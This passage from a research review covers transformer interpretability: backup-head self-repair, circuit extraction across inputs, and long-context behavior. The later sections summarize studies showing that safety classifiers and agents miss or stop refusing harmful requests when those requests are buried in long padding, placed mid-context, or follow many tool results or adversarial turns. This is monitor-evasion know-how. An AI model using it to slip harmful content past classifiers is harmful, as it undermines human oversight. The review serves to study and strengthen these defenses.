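Partial removal can show whether there is such a threshold. Gong and colleagues reduced the output of the three main name movers in four equal steps.

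| Share of output removed | Size of the backups' output (intact = 1) | Margin lost when a backup is also removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures rise in nearly equal steps from the start, which counts against the idea that backups wait for a failure and then switch on. This evidence comes from the researchers who call the backups dormant, and they themselves describe the response as graded. The two groups therefore disagree less about the measurements than about how to interpret them.

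However, these figures are averages over many prompts, and averaging can hide a sudden change. If a backup head turned on suddenly on each prompt, but at removal levels spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the average would rise in a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues' averages over prompt pairs have the same weakness. Response curves for individual prompts would show whether the heads change suddenly or gradually.

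Another useful test would be to strengthen the main heads' signal. If the coupling is always active, a stronger signal should push the backups' contributions below their normal level. A fully dormant head would have no contribution to reduce. The doses in the IOI experiment ran from ½ down to −7, so none strengthened the signal. In a similar test, Rushing and Nanda added a multiple of a head's own output to its input, and some heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added. This supports a continuous response, but only to a head's own signal.

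Researchers could also leave the network intact and compare prompts on which the name movers are strong or weak. If the coupling is active, the backups should contribute more when the name movers are even slightly weaker. If it works like a switch, the backups' contribution should not change until the name movers' signal falls below some threshold.

So far, the evidence favors a gradual response, but this doesn't mean that all repair is released opposition. The eight backups together contribute +0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they already support the correct name, and they support it more after ablation. Head 10.7 helps by suppressing the correct name less. Both have negative slopes and can be called counterweights, but only the backups do more of the main heads' copying.

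### Whether removal changes the mechanism

If the ablation activates a dormant pathway, the model gives the same answer through a different mechanism. A monitor that checks whether the main name movers supply the answer would then raise a false alarm, just as a monitor that checks for an adder would for the lookup table that adds correctly without one. If the same couplings are only responding to a weaker signal, the mechanism can be described as unchanged, provided the description includes those couplings. Its parts contribute different amounts because one of their inputs is different.

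A tester who knows only that a backup exists can't predict how much of a loss it will cover. Measuring the slope of the backup's response lets them estimate how it will respond to a partial loss, but only within the range where the slope holds. The response levels off at larger doses, so the backup can fail to compensate for a large enough disturbance even if the coupling is unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can also create internal values that no input would produce and that training never prepared the network to handle. They found that the self-repair caused by normalization was a side effect of the arithmetic, though they had first assumed that self-repair served a purpose. Ablation shows that GPT-2 small can name Mary without its main name movers, but it doesn't show that any prompt would make the model do so.

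Rushing and Nanda report that on a wider range of text, the backup heads sometimes copy names in the intact model, so they may have a role in normal use. They suggest that the same signal can activate both groups of heads, and that the earlier ones usually act on it first. This finding is more relevant to untested inputs than the ablation result, because it doesn't depend on altering the network. Even so, self-repair does not protect the model from every difficult input, and the model still makes errors on prompts that repeat both names.

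### Corrupted inputs

Models can also answer correctly when words are misspelled or missing, which is a more natural disturbance than ablation. Garg and Beck (2026) studied how they do this in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* and call the problem "related but distinct" from repair after ablation. They trained small transformers without MLPs to continue uncorrupted number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. A ten-layer model still gave the right answer about half the time with 40 percent of the numbers corrupted.

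To find where the corruption mattered, they replaced vectors from a corrupted run with vectors from a clean one. In the first layer, a replacement at a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as one at an uncorrupted position. By the fourth or fifth layer, uncorrupted positions mattered more, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from the position that predicts the next number. Pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on questions in English. Part of this pattern would appear even without repair, because a transformer makes its prediction from the last position's vector, so information from other positions has to reach it.

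Garg and Beck also removed four, six or all eight heads from a single layer of a small model. Accuracy on corrupted sequences, averaged across layers, stayed close to normal. This suggests that recovery doesn't usually depend on the heads in any one layer, though an average could hide a layer that matters. The experiment doesn't show whether heads in other layers compensated.

A model can answer a corrupted input correctly without any compensation. In 2, 4, 6, 99, 10, 12, for example, the rule is still clear from the other numbers, so a network that combines evidence from the whole sequence could continue it correctly using the same heads in the same way. Garg and Beck count an input as repaired whenever the model still gives the right answer, so their success rates include such cases.

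Their analysis of failures is more informative about operating range. They moved the last position's vector in steps from its clean value to its corrupted value and compared the change in the answer's logit with a straight-line prediction. For small steps, the prediction was good whether or not the model answered the corrupted input correctly. For the full step in the final layer, the prediction error was about six to eight times larger on inputs the model got wrong than on those it got right. As in the dose experiments, the response was nearly linear near normal values and less predictable further away. This is a correlation, so the curved response might not cause the wrong answers.

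A simple classifier could also partly predict failures from the models' internal values. Using only the first layer's output at the end of the corrupted prompt, it scored an average of 0.78 across five pretrained models, where 0.5 is guessing. In a test on factual questions, the tenth of inputs it rated riskiest contained between 16 and 33 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the type of corruption. A developer could use these ratings to choose which answers to check, but checking only that tenth would miss most failures.

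Researchers could use the IOI circuit to test more directly whether corrupted inputs trigger self-repair. They could misspell one mention of a name, leave the network intact, and measure the contributions of the main name movers and the backups. If the backups contributed more on exactly the prompts where the main heads contributed less, and the answer stayed correct, a typo would have produced the same kind of compensation as an ablation.

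## Comparisons of circuits extracted from different inputs

Researchers can compare name movers and backups on misspelled prompts because they already know which heads to measure. For most tasks they don't, so they extract one circuit from each kind of prompt and compare the two. If the circuits differ, the model may be using different mechanisms, but the extraction method can also produce different circuits when the model uses the same mechanism for both.

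### How a method can create a difference

Extraction starts with ordinary prompts and corrupted versions that lack the information needed for the answer. Researchers describe the network as a graph, in which each edge carries the output of one attention head or MLP to a later one. An automated method called ACDC goes through the edges one at a time. It replaces the value on each edge with the value from the corrupted prompt, and permanently removes the edge if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. To test the circuit on other prompts, researchers put corrupted values on every edge outside it and count how often the model still answers correctly.

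This procedure is unstable when a model has spare pathways, such as backup heads. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information, so either one is enough, and the threshold is 0.0010. On one set of prompts, replacing A changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC drops A and must then keep B. On another set, replacing A changes the output by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps A and can then drop B. The two circuits have no edge in common, although the model uses both edges on both sets.

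The choice of extraction method can affect the resulting circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, so identical circuits score 1. The overlap averaged 0.23 when two methods extracted circuits for the same task, and 0.56 when one of those methods extracted circuits for two different tasks.

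### Seventy-five circuits for one task

To separate the model's contribution from the method's, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues changed the words in a prompt without changing the task (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Each prompt contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the sixth. All the words in a prompt come from one of four bands, based on how often they occur in the models' training text. The bands have the same mix of word lengths. A control condition draws words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

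Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits, three per condition, each from fresh prompts. The table shows the circuits' average accuracy and the average overlap between their edges.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
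| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Two circuits from the same frequency band differed almost as much as two from different bands. The small gap between same-band and different-band pairs was statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps. But circuits with little in common worked nearly as well on each other's words as on the words they were extracted from.

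These averages don't show that accuracy depended on the direction of transfer. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 percent accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands were only 71.7 percent accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words contain more edges, including most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

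They also looked for a core shared by the conditions. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in the four larger models, so edges found in only one or two conditions contributed almost nothing. But in the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions kept only 14 percent of the circuit's accuracy, probably because ACDC does not always keep the same one of several equivalent routes, as with A and B.

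Another of their results is less informative than it seems. They added the edges specific to one band to the edges found in all five conditions, and report that this raised accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on that band. But the gains equal the whole accuracy gap between the five-condition core and the full circuits, so the added edges seem to have included many that several bands share, which would be expected to help those bands too.

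Interchange interventions on the full models avoid the problems of extraction. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the last position's vector from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, at least 94 percent of these swaps changed the output to the first prompt's answer, and the success rate for swaps within a band was within half a percentage point of that for swaps between bands. These results are from late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the vector probably already contains the answer. They are therefore good evidence that the last layers read the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that earlier layers find it in the same way.

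### A control with two known rules

A failure to find different mechanisms means little if the tests can't detect them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of the prompt indicated which one to use. One rule required copying a token from the prompt, and the other required recalling an answer from a table memorized in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and removing MLPs impaired recall but not copying.

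In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly to each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore distinguish mechanisms that use different kinds of component, but they might miss subtler differences.

Small differences are harder to rule out. Circuits in the copying task were 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate on their own condition than on others. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this an artifact of the corrupted values, since it disappears when they set the edges outside the circuit to zero. But the circuits in the three largest models barely work under that test, so it couldn't detect a two-point advantage. When they set those edges to average values instead, the advantage in these models was 5 to 7 points, though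 not statistically significant. They estimate that their main test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones.

The tests also treat an edge as the same regardless of where in the prompt the model uses it or what information it carries, so they can't detect differences in either. Word frequency does affect the models' processing in at least one way. When the researchers converted each layer's vector into a prediction, the prediction settled at a later layer for rare words than for common ones, though they don't know why.

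In a smaller experiment, where the models chose between "is" and "are", circuits also transferred well between bands. Circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band in only one of the five models, by 1.9 points. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

### One circuit that contains two mechanisms

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of extracting one circuit and concluding that the model has one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created this situation deliberately. They mixed addition problems with prompts that list which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and end with "Box D contains the" for the model to complete. They then extracted circuits from Llama 3.1 8B, each containing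 5 percent of the model's edges. A circuit scores 1 if it prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does no better than a model with corrupted values on every edge.

| Prompts used for extraction | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The edges of the circuit from the mixed prompts show that it combines two mechanisms. It shares 15 percent of them with only the addition circuit, 55 percent with only the box circuit and 28 percent with both. This can't be inferred from its scores, because the circuit does well on both tasks.

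This happens because the method scores each edge's importance on every prompt and then averages the scores. If one edge scores 1 on addition and 0 on boxes, and another does the reverse, both average 0.5 and rank above an edge that scores 0.3 on everything, so both enter the circuit.

Even within a single task, a circuit extracted from one kind of input can fail on another. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models by testing each variant's circuit on the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit extracted from questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

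The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms within one task. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one variant's mechanism may include the other's. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the loss was larger than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. This criterion doesn't account for variation between repeated extractions, but in the Pythia models, repeated extractions from the same band worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. Such variation is therefore unlikely to explain a fall as large as that from 0.93 to 0.27.

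### Grouping prompts before extraction

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the prompts into groups before extracting a circuit from each group. For each prompt, they list the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total importance. They compress each list to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar numbers. The method uses no labels for individual prompts.

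Every group it produced contained prompts from only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. All of the IOI prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the box prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent for random groups.

Different wording can change which edges matter without changing the procedure, so separation into groups is weak evidence of different mechanisms on its own. A better test is whether each group's circuit works on one variant and not on the other. This pattern was clear in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two. On the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping. For these comparisons within a task, Rai and colleagues also gave the method the number of groups. They treat the groups as hypotheses, and these results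 don't support a stronger claim.

The two studies' findings are largely compatible because the studies changed the input in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but not the structure, while many of Rai and colleagues' variants changed the structure. The studies agree on their most similar tasks. One of Rai and colleagues' tasks also required the model to copy from a repeated sequence, and circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of its variants.

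Both studies also suggest that overlap is a poor predictor of function. In the largest Pythia model, circuits with an overlap of 0.37 transferred well on average, while the seven pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45. The studies used different models and methods, so this comparison is rough.

They differ more over how to interpret one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to circuit size, but that can't explain the results of Rai and colleagues, whose circuits all contained the same share of the model's edges.

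### The IOI circuit on other prompts

On IOI prompts that repeat both names, the original circuit suppresses only "John" because it has no connections for the second "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues extracted new circuits from such prompts, they found the same 26 heads. The original circuit has 110 edges, and each extra mention of Mary adds ten, which carry information about that mention to the heads that detect repetition. With one extra mention, the new edges lowered the circuit's margin in favor of "Mary" from 2.72 to 1.62. The full model's margin was 2.12. Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding edges to the original, which made them more likely to find reuse, but their separate measurements of the heads' effects also suggest that the heads are reused.

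The order of the names matters. The model did better when Mary came before John, and one early head attended mainly to whichever name came first. Averaging over both orders would hide this difference.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid such averages by tracing a circuit for each prompt. When a head attends to a word, their method splits the outputs of earlier components into small parts that each affect the head's attention score. It removes the most influential parts until the head stops attending to that word. They call the removed parts signals and trace each one back to its source in the same way.

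In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits fell into families that depended on the order of the names, while in Pythia 160M the families depended on smaller changes in wording. The same heads received different signals in different families. Franco and colleagues compared IOI prompts in four languages and found that the circuits shared components but the signals were often specific to one language. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, this study did not test whether a circuit from one family works on another family's prompts, so the families may differ less in function than in their signals.

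Whether circuits from different inputs show "the same" mechanism depends on the level of description. In Li and Subramani's experiments, a median of 89 percent of the heads and MLPs in a single prompt's circuit also appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task, compared with 4 percent for individual neurons. But with the same extraction method, removing another task's heads and MLPs did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The effect of removing neurons was much more specific to the task. Finding that the usual heads and MLPs matter on a new input is therefore weak evidence that the model is using the usual mechanism, because many of them would matter on a different task too.

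### Stable circuits and generalization

A model that uses one procedure throughout a task might be more reliable on new inputs than one that switches between several. Sun (2025) tests this idea in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* by scoring each edge on how much ablating it changes the model's performance. Stability is the average rank correlation between the scores for different parts of a task. It is 1 if the edges have the same order of importance in every part.

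In Sun's first experiment, Gemma 2 2B added pairs of numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. The scores fell into about five groups. Sums with the longer number first were mostly in different groups from those with the longer number second. Accuracy also differed between the two orders, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. A model with one general procedure for addition should treat 1234 + 56 and 56 + 1234 alike, so these results fit Sun's idea.

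These results show only a correlation, and Sun calls the causal link "potential". Low accuracy could also make the circuits look unstable. An edge's score depends on how ablating it changes performance, so the scores may be small and noisy on sums that the model mostly gets wrong. Their order would then vary even if the mechanism didn't. Sun also measured accuracy on the same 64 combinations used to compare the circuits, so the experiment did not test whether stability predicts accuracy on other lengths.

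In another experiment, the model phi-1.5 evaluated expressions such as "not (True)". When "not" was the only operator, adding parentheses changed the circuits, and performance fell by 40 percent. When the expressions also contained "and", the circuits changed too, but performance stayed about the same. Sun considers the second change appropriate because parentheses can change the meaning of those expressions. That is reasonable, but it means a tester can treat a changed circuit as a sign of a problem only if they already know which inputs should share a procedure.

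In the experiment closest to an intervention, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised both circuit stability and accuracy. But written steps also give a model more computation and more text to draw on, which could improve its answers whether or not its circuits became more stable. Sun divided the questions into five groups at random, so stability here measures variation between random samples, not between different kinds of question.

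From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the overlap between repeated extractions fell from 0.795 to 0.385, while accuracy on the copying task rose from between 30 and 67 percent, depending on the band, to at least 92.9 percent. Overlap is a different measure from Sun's rank correlation, and larger models contain more equivalent routes that ACDC could select. Even so, a model's extracted circuits can vary more as its answers become more reliable.

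## Measurements of retrieval and safety behavior in long contexts

Researchers can study how a model handles long inputs without extracting a circuit. They can place one relevant passage in a long text, measure how much attention it gets and check whether the model still acts on it. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) does this with safety classifiers, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Developers use them to check a chatbot's incoming requests and its replies.

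### Harmful passages in neutral text

Chen and colleagues took short passages with known labels from 17 public test sets and surrounded each with Wikipedia text to make texts of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 classifiers, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. With those two at the strict setting, the classifiers detected on average 76.04 percent of the harmful passages in the shortest texts and 25.10 percent in the longest, though the size of the drop varied greatly.

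| Classifier | Detected at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |

On average, the classifiers labeled safe passages correctly almost as often in long texts as in short ones. Length therefore mostly made them more likely to answer "safe". WildGuard is a partial exception. It gave no readable verdict on 40 percent of the longest texts, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors.

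The harmful passage also makes up a smaller share of a longer text. To separate this dilution from the effect of length itself, Chen and colleagues filled some texts by repeating the harmful passage. Detection then fell only from 85.41 to 67.50 percent, so they attribute most of the original decline to dilution. However, length may reduce detection more than this comparison suggests, because repetition also adds evidence: 32,000 words of harmful text should be easier to recognize than 256.

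Classifiers also detected harmful requests better at the beginning or end of a text than in the middle, and the gap grew from about 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384 words. A request takes up the same share of the text in every position, so its share can't explain the difference between positions.

### From attention to verdict

In six of the classifiers, Chen and colleagues measured attention from the last position in the input, where the model outputs its classification. Averaged over all heads, attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of only 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest texts and the longest, which were 128 times as long. Attention therefore still strongly favored the passage over the words around it. The theorem that attention must eventually disperse sets only an upper limit on each weight, so it doesn't predict this rate of decline.

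The next measurement was the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". On harmful passages, this margin shrank in all six classifiers as the neutral text grew, and in several it often became negative, so the classifier labeled the text "safe". When the harmful passage filled the whole text, the margin mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

Chen and colleagues then compared attention, margin and detection across the six classifiers and eight lengths. After they removed the part of each measure that length could predict, attention and margin correlated at 0.65, margin and detection at 0.83, and attention and detection at 0.56. They describe these correlations as consistent with a causal chain but do not claim that they prove one. The 48 data points come from only six classifiers, so they are not independent. The correlation between margin and detection is also unsurprising, because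 the margin largely determines the verdict.

Some heads gave the harmful passage much more attention than others did. Chen and colleagues divided each head's attention per token on the passage by its attention per token on the surrounding text. They ranked the heads by this ratio at each length, averaged the ranks over all eight lengths and selected the top 5 percent.

The selected heads still favored harmful passages in the longest texts, but this is not independent evidence that the mechanism stayed the same, because a head could get a high score only by ranking high at most lengths. A fairer test would select heads using only short texts and then examine them on long ones. That test would still not show whether the heads pass on the same information, because it would measure only where they attend.

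### Restoring detection

Chen and colleagues also intervened on the selected heads by multiplying their attention on the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. For example, if a head gives the passage 2 percent of its attention, multiplying by 8 raises this to 14 percent after rescaling. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points, respectively, while the same change to randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

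This is causal evidence that attention from the selected heads contributes to detection. The comparison with random heads is less informative, because most of them probably gave the passage little attention initially. If a head gives the passage 0.1 percent of its attention, multiplying by 8 raises that to only 0.8 percent.

Hiding the neutral text had a larger effect. Detection rose from 47.8 to 70.2 percent when the classifiers could attend only to the harmful passage and the standard parts of the prompt. It fell to 24.0 percent when they could attend to an equal amount of neutral text instead of the harmful passage, so the gain came from keeping the relevant text, not just from having less text. But the classifiers still answered "unsafe" for that 24.0 percent of inputs with the harmful passage hidden, so some of their correct verdicts on the full texts may not have depended on the passage.

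The starting figure of 47.8 percent is also higher than the detection rates in the main results, where the same six classifiers detected about 40 percent of passages at 16,384 words and 29 percent at 32,768. The intervention may have used different samples or scoring, so the changes are more informative than the absolute levels.

Unlike these interventions, two other methods don't require knowing where the harmful passage is. One lowers the softmax temperature in selected heads, and the other splits the text into chunks and labels the whole text unsafe if the classifier flags any chunk. Chen and colleagues compared them by F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed passages and false alarms. At 32,768 words, the average score was 40.2 without correction, 56.2 with the temperature halved in the top 10 percent of heads, and 78.1 with 256-word chunks. Cutting the temperature to a tenth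 of normal in the same heads gave only 48.6, which fits the earlier finding that overly sharp attention can concentrate on the wrong token.

Chunking leaves the network unchanged, so its success is the best evidence that the classifiers could still recognize many of the passages they missed. The long inputs were outside their operating range. But chunking also raised the false alarm rate on harmless texts of that length from about 16 percent to 45 percent. Rare mistakes add up over 128 chunks. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of chunks, independently of one another, it would flag 47 percent of such texts.

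### Conflicting statements in retrieval

In a simpler task, neutral text barely reduced accuracy for most of the models tested. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, placed a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, then asked five small models for the code. Four stayed at least 97 percent accurate up to about 4,000 tokens, and one of these, Qwen2.5 1.5B, was still at least 96 percent accurate at 32,000. The fifth, OLMo 2 1B, fell to 91 percent at 2,048 tokens.

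Liu then filled the same space with sentences of the same form, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B fell to between 11 and 21 percent on texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same noun. On texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97 to 100 percent accurate without such a conflict and 25 to 52 percent accurate with at least one.

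Conflicting codes, like the decoys that Ghaffari and colleagues used, leave the question with no single right answer, so low accuracy is weak evidence that attention failed. The texts of about 32,000 tokens contained an average of 50 conflicting codes. Every text of at least 4,096 tokens contained at least one, so the experiment doesn't show how similar sentences without conflicts would affect accuracy at those lengths.

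Liu also measured attention on the sentence containing the right code, using the eight heads in each model that attended to it most when it appeared alone. Liu therefore selected the heads on short inputs, whereas "LongGuard" selected them by how they behaved in longer texts. The logarithm of this attention explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in how much the models' confidence in the right code fell, while the logarithm of the text's length explained only 2 to 8 percent. These lengths varied only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which limited how much length could explain, but attention was also the better predictor between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens in the two models tested at those lengths.

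On texts without conflicts, however, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variance. Most of its predictive power therefore comes from texts where several sentences answer the question equally well, and on those even a head that works perfectly would have to divide its attention. Liu did not test whether altering attention changes the answer, so Chen and colleagues provide stronger causal evidence, although the effect they found was modest.

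Liu's measurements also suggest how a model can tolerate some dilution of attention. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, confidence in the right code hardly fell until attention on that code dropped to about 0.35, then fell steeply.

Liu found that hiding neutral text could reduce accuracy more than leaving it visible. When Qwen2.5 1.5B could not attend to the neutral text but the token positions still counted it, accuracy at 32,000 tokens was 48 to 54 percent. The hidden text leaves a long gap between the positions of the visible tokens, which would not have occurred in the model's training. If the hiding test by Chen and colleagues left similar gaps, its result of 70.2 percent may understate how well the classifiers recognize the passages by themselves.

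Added text can lower accuracy on some tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 59.1 percent without added text, 57.5 percent with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0 percent with the same amount of blank space.

### Why neutral text hurts some classifiers

One possible reason for the difference is that neutral text counts as evidence in classification but not in retrieval. Random words don't favor any particular code, so the sentence containing the code can receive much less attention and still determine the answer. But a harmless paragraph may count in favor of labeling the whole text "safe".

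Suppose a classifier adds up evidence weighted by attention, with +1 for the harmful passage and −0.1 for neutral text, and outputs "unsafe" if the total is positive. If the passage gets 30 percent of the attention, the total is 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23. If its share falls to 6 percent, the total is 0.06 − 0.094 = −0.034, and the output changes to "safe". If neutral text contributed nothing, the total would still be positive. Chiang and Cholak's two hand-built networks differed in the same way.

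Liu's question also repeats most of the hidden sentence, which gives an attention head an exact phrase to match, whereas a classifier has to find harmful text without being given its wording. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment tested them. A direct test would give the same model both tasks on the same texts.

The task can't be the whole explanation, because some models classify very long texts well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The long prompts contained these requests among computer code and were up to a million tokens long. Some of the methods were probes, small classifiers that read another model's internal values, here those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attention probe takes an average of the values from all positions, weighted using softmax. In the other methods,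 a Gemini model read the prompt and gave a verdict.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same training, but highest scores replace the average in testing | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
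| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

The first two rows show that the first probe lost signs of the attack by averaging its scores. A probe trained the same way found every long attack when it used the highest scores instead, so Gemini's internal values still contained those signs. But in a long harmless prompt, some position is likely to score high by chance, and this second probe raised false alarms on 44 percent of such prompts. Averaging over windows of ten tokens and then taking the highest average worked better. It missed 3.0 percent of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.2 percent.

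Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did about as well on long prompts as on short ones, while Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks. All three had the same task and prompts, so the difference must come from the models themselves. Their size or their training on long texts could explain it, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Small differences between the short-prompt and long-prompt results mean little, because Kramár and colleagues used different requests for each.

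Training on short labeled passages can't be the only cause of missed harmful text, either. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special training as safety classifiers. The models had to identify the harmful sentences in numbered lists. They found a smaller share as the lists grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens and the harmful sentences became sparser. They found explicit insults and threats more reliably than implied harmful statements.

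In this task, a harmless sentence is not evidence that another sentence is safe, so the weighted-vote explanation doesn't apply directly. The models often flagged more than half of the sentences when judging them one at a time, and were more selective when judging a list. Part of the lower detection rate may therefore come from the models being less likely to flag any sentence, harmful or not.

### Refusal by agents under padding

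A change in how often a model refuses is harder to interpret than a change in a classifier's verdicts. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) measured refusals in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools. It gave the agents harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, mostly random tokens, after the task description.

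GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 percent of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40 percent with 200,000 tokens of padding. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80 percent, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10 percent, while the main text says the rate halved, which would be about 40 percent. The paper includes a graph but no table of exact values. Two other models changed less. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was fairly stable until the padding approached the longest input it accepts.

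With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. The drop in Grok's refusals doesn't show that it would carry out more harmful tasks, because it could no longer complete even harmless ones. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the new refusals had causes other than safety training.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) supports that suspicion with results on questions that rest on a false assumption. Claude Haiku declined to answer 0 percent of these questions when the surrounding text was about 2,000 tokens long and 89.6 percent when it was 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5, a more recent model, declined 78.8 percent at 512,000 tokens. A refusal rate can therefore rise on long inputs for reasons other than recognizing a harmful request.

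Padding placed before the task description did less damage than the same amount of padding placed after it, so the distance between the task and the model's response probably matters in addition to dilution. Hadeliya and colleagues accessed the models only through online services, some of which may add their own safety filters, and measured nothing inside the models. Their results therefore can't show which mechanism changed, or whether any did.

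A more realistic way to lengthen an agent's input is to have it use tools and accumulate the results. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) studied models that read both images and text. Without tools, these models almost always refused requests they should have refused, but they failed to refuse more often as tool results accumulated. Repeating the original request and image before the final decision lowered the failure rate by 7.6 percent on average. The paper attributes the failures to dilution, but repetition also moves the request closer to the response and presents it twice, so the test doesn't isolate dilution.

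When an agent works for longer, its context grows and it takes more steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied context length and the number of steps separately in tests of business decisions. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied an agent's odds of success by about 0.64. The figure was 0.67 when the context was padded, which is not a statistically reliable difference, and 0.50 when the context was shortened. Padding lowered success overall but did not make it fall faster with each added step, so the paper attributes the decline over added steps to the number of dependent steps. These were not safety tests, but they show that a failure late in a long task need not come from the length of the text.

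The content of a conversation can also affect how safely a model replies. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all replies were safe at the start, but by the eleventh level about 45 percent were. In much longer conversations, one model's replies became less safe even as the simulated user's messages became safer. Earlier harmful requests and the model's own unsafe replies were still in the context and could influence later replies, though the paper doesn't claim that they were the only cause.

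### Harmful aims that a model must infer

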